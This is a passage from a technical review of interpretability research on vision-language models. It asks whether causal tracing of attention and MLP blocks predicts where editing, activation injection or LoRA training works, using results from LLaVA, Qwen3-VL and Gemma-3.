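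*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces causal tracing with a faster measure because tracing every image and question would take too much computation. It applies the logit lens at the last token before and after each MLP block, then edits the blocks in the second half of the network that most raise the log probability of the new answer. This method picks blocks that already push towards the new answer, whether or not they produced the old one. It also considers only MLP blocks, so its success could not show that MLP blocks matter more than attention modules.

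### Strengthening outputs from the middle layers

An intervention by Li and colleagues uses both kinds of block. Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection, records the last token's attention outputs in the three layers with the highest recovery rates, RR. It then adds these outputs to attention outputs in up to ten later layers:

a_new(l) = a(l) + λ_a · [RR(k₁)·a(k₁) + RR(k₂)·a(k₂) + RR(k₃)·a(k₃)]

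Only source layers before layer l contribute. The method then scales the result back to the original length of a(l), so only the vector's direction changes. It treats MLP outputs the same way, with their own recovery rates and strength.

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial questions with several versions of the method, tuning the strength of the injection separately for each:

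| Injected outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.96% |
| Attention and MLP | 85.17% |
| Attention only | 84.93% |
| MLP only | 85.07% |
| Whole residual stream | 84.50% |
| Attention and MLP, first ten layers only | 78.46% |
| Attention and MLP, last ten layers only | 80.42% |
| Attention and MLP, without weighting by recovery rate | 84.42% |

The method achieved at least 96% of its full gain with either attention or MLP blocks alone. Using both added only 0.10 to 0.24 points, or three to seven more correct answers out of 3,000. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that both kinds of block play a critical role. If the two have different functions at the last token, this intervention does not reveal them.

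Ignoring the individual recovery rates when setting the strengths lowered performance by only 0.75 points. The choice of layers mattered far more. Restricting the method to the first ten layers removed the whole gain, and restricting it to the last ten removed most of it. This supports the trace's emphasis on the middle layers, though a comparison with randomly chosen middle layers would show how much the individual recovery rates help.

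The 6.21-point gain also looks larger than V-SEAM's partly because the starting points differ. Wang and colleagues report 83.5% for the unmodified LLaVA on the adversarial subset, 4.5 points above what Li and colleagues report. After the interventions, the results are much closer, at 84.3% and 85.17% respectively.

### Training the highest-ranked blocks

Sato and Loem (2026), in *因果追跡に基づく VLMのモジュール重要度推定と LoRA適用先選択の検証*, directly tested whether traced blocks are better places to train a VLM than random ones. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-4B on knowledge tasks, which require facts from outside the picture, and perception tasks, which involve reading text in documents, infographics and photographs.

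The tracing added noise to the question's vectors, then restored one attention or MLP output at a time. In Qwen3-VL, the ten highest-ranked modules for the knowledge group were nine MLP blocks and one attention module, most of them in the last eight layers. For the perception group, they were six attention modules and four MLP blocks.

They then trained the models with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They placed these matrices in every module, in the ten highest-ranked modules or in ten random ones, and averaged the random results over three draws:

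| Where they trained | Qwen3-VL, knowledge | Qwen3-VL, perception | Gemma-3, knowledge | Gemma-3, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 41.7% | 76.5% | 43.3% | 53.9% |
| Every module | 61.4% | 81.8% | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| Ten random modules | 59.9% | 79.8% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Ten highest-ranked modules | 58.6% | 78.3% | 52.6% | 54.4% |

The highest-ranked modules did worse than the random ones in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Sato and Loem also selected the modules whose importance differed most between the two groups of tasks, but these only came close to the random results. The small deficits are uncertain because there were three random draws and the random sets had slightly more trainable parameters, but tracing gave no advantage in any comparison.

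One likely reason is that the trace corrupted only the question. Like the tracing by Basu and colleagues, it therefore cannot show how the model processes the visual tokens, and Sato and Loem acknowledge that it may miss visual circuits in the perception tasks. Many of the highest-ranked modules were also close to the output, where they may only pass on an answer from earlier layers. Learning a task may require changing those earlier layers.

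### Influence and division of labour

An intervention supports a division of labour only if changing attention and changing MLP blocks have different effects, and the proposed roles predict the difference. None of these experiments meets that standard. V-SEAM's rescaling comes closest for attention, because it improves answers to open colour questions and the helpful heads attend to the relevant objects. MultEdit shows only that early MLP blocks can influence the answer. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of block directly and found almost no difference. Sato and Loem's traces differed between tasks, but their training experiment did not confirm that the traced modules were the right ones to change.

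A stronger test would use the earlier pair of questions, "Is the shirt red?" and "Is the shirt green?", and change both kinds of block. If the shirt is red and an attention output carries its colour, shifting that output towards its value for a green shirt should reverse both answers. If a late MLP output carries the verdict, shifting it from its value for "no" towards its value for "yes" should push both answers towards "yes". Researchers would need to make similar-sized changes in both kinds of block and repeat them in layers with low tracing scores. If those layers responded in the same way, the trace would have identified places where the model is easy to steer, but no special site for the cue or the decision.
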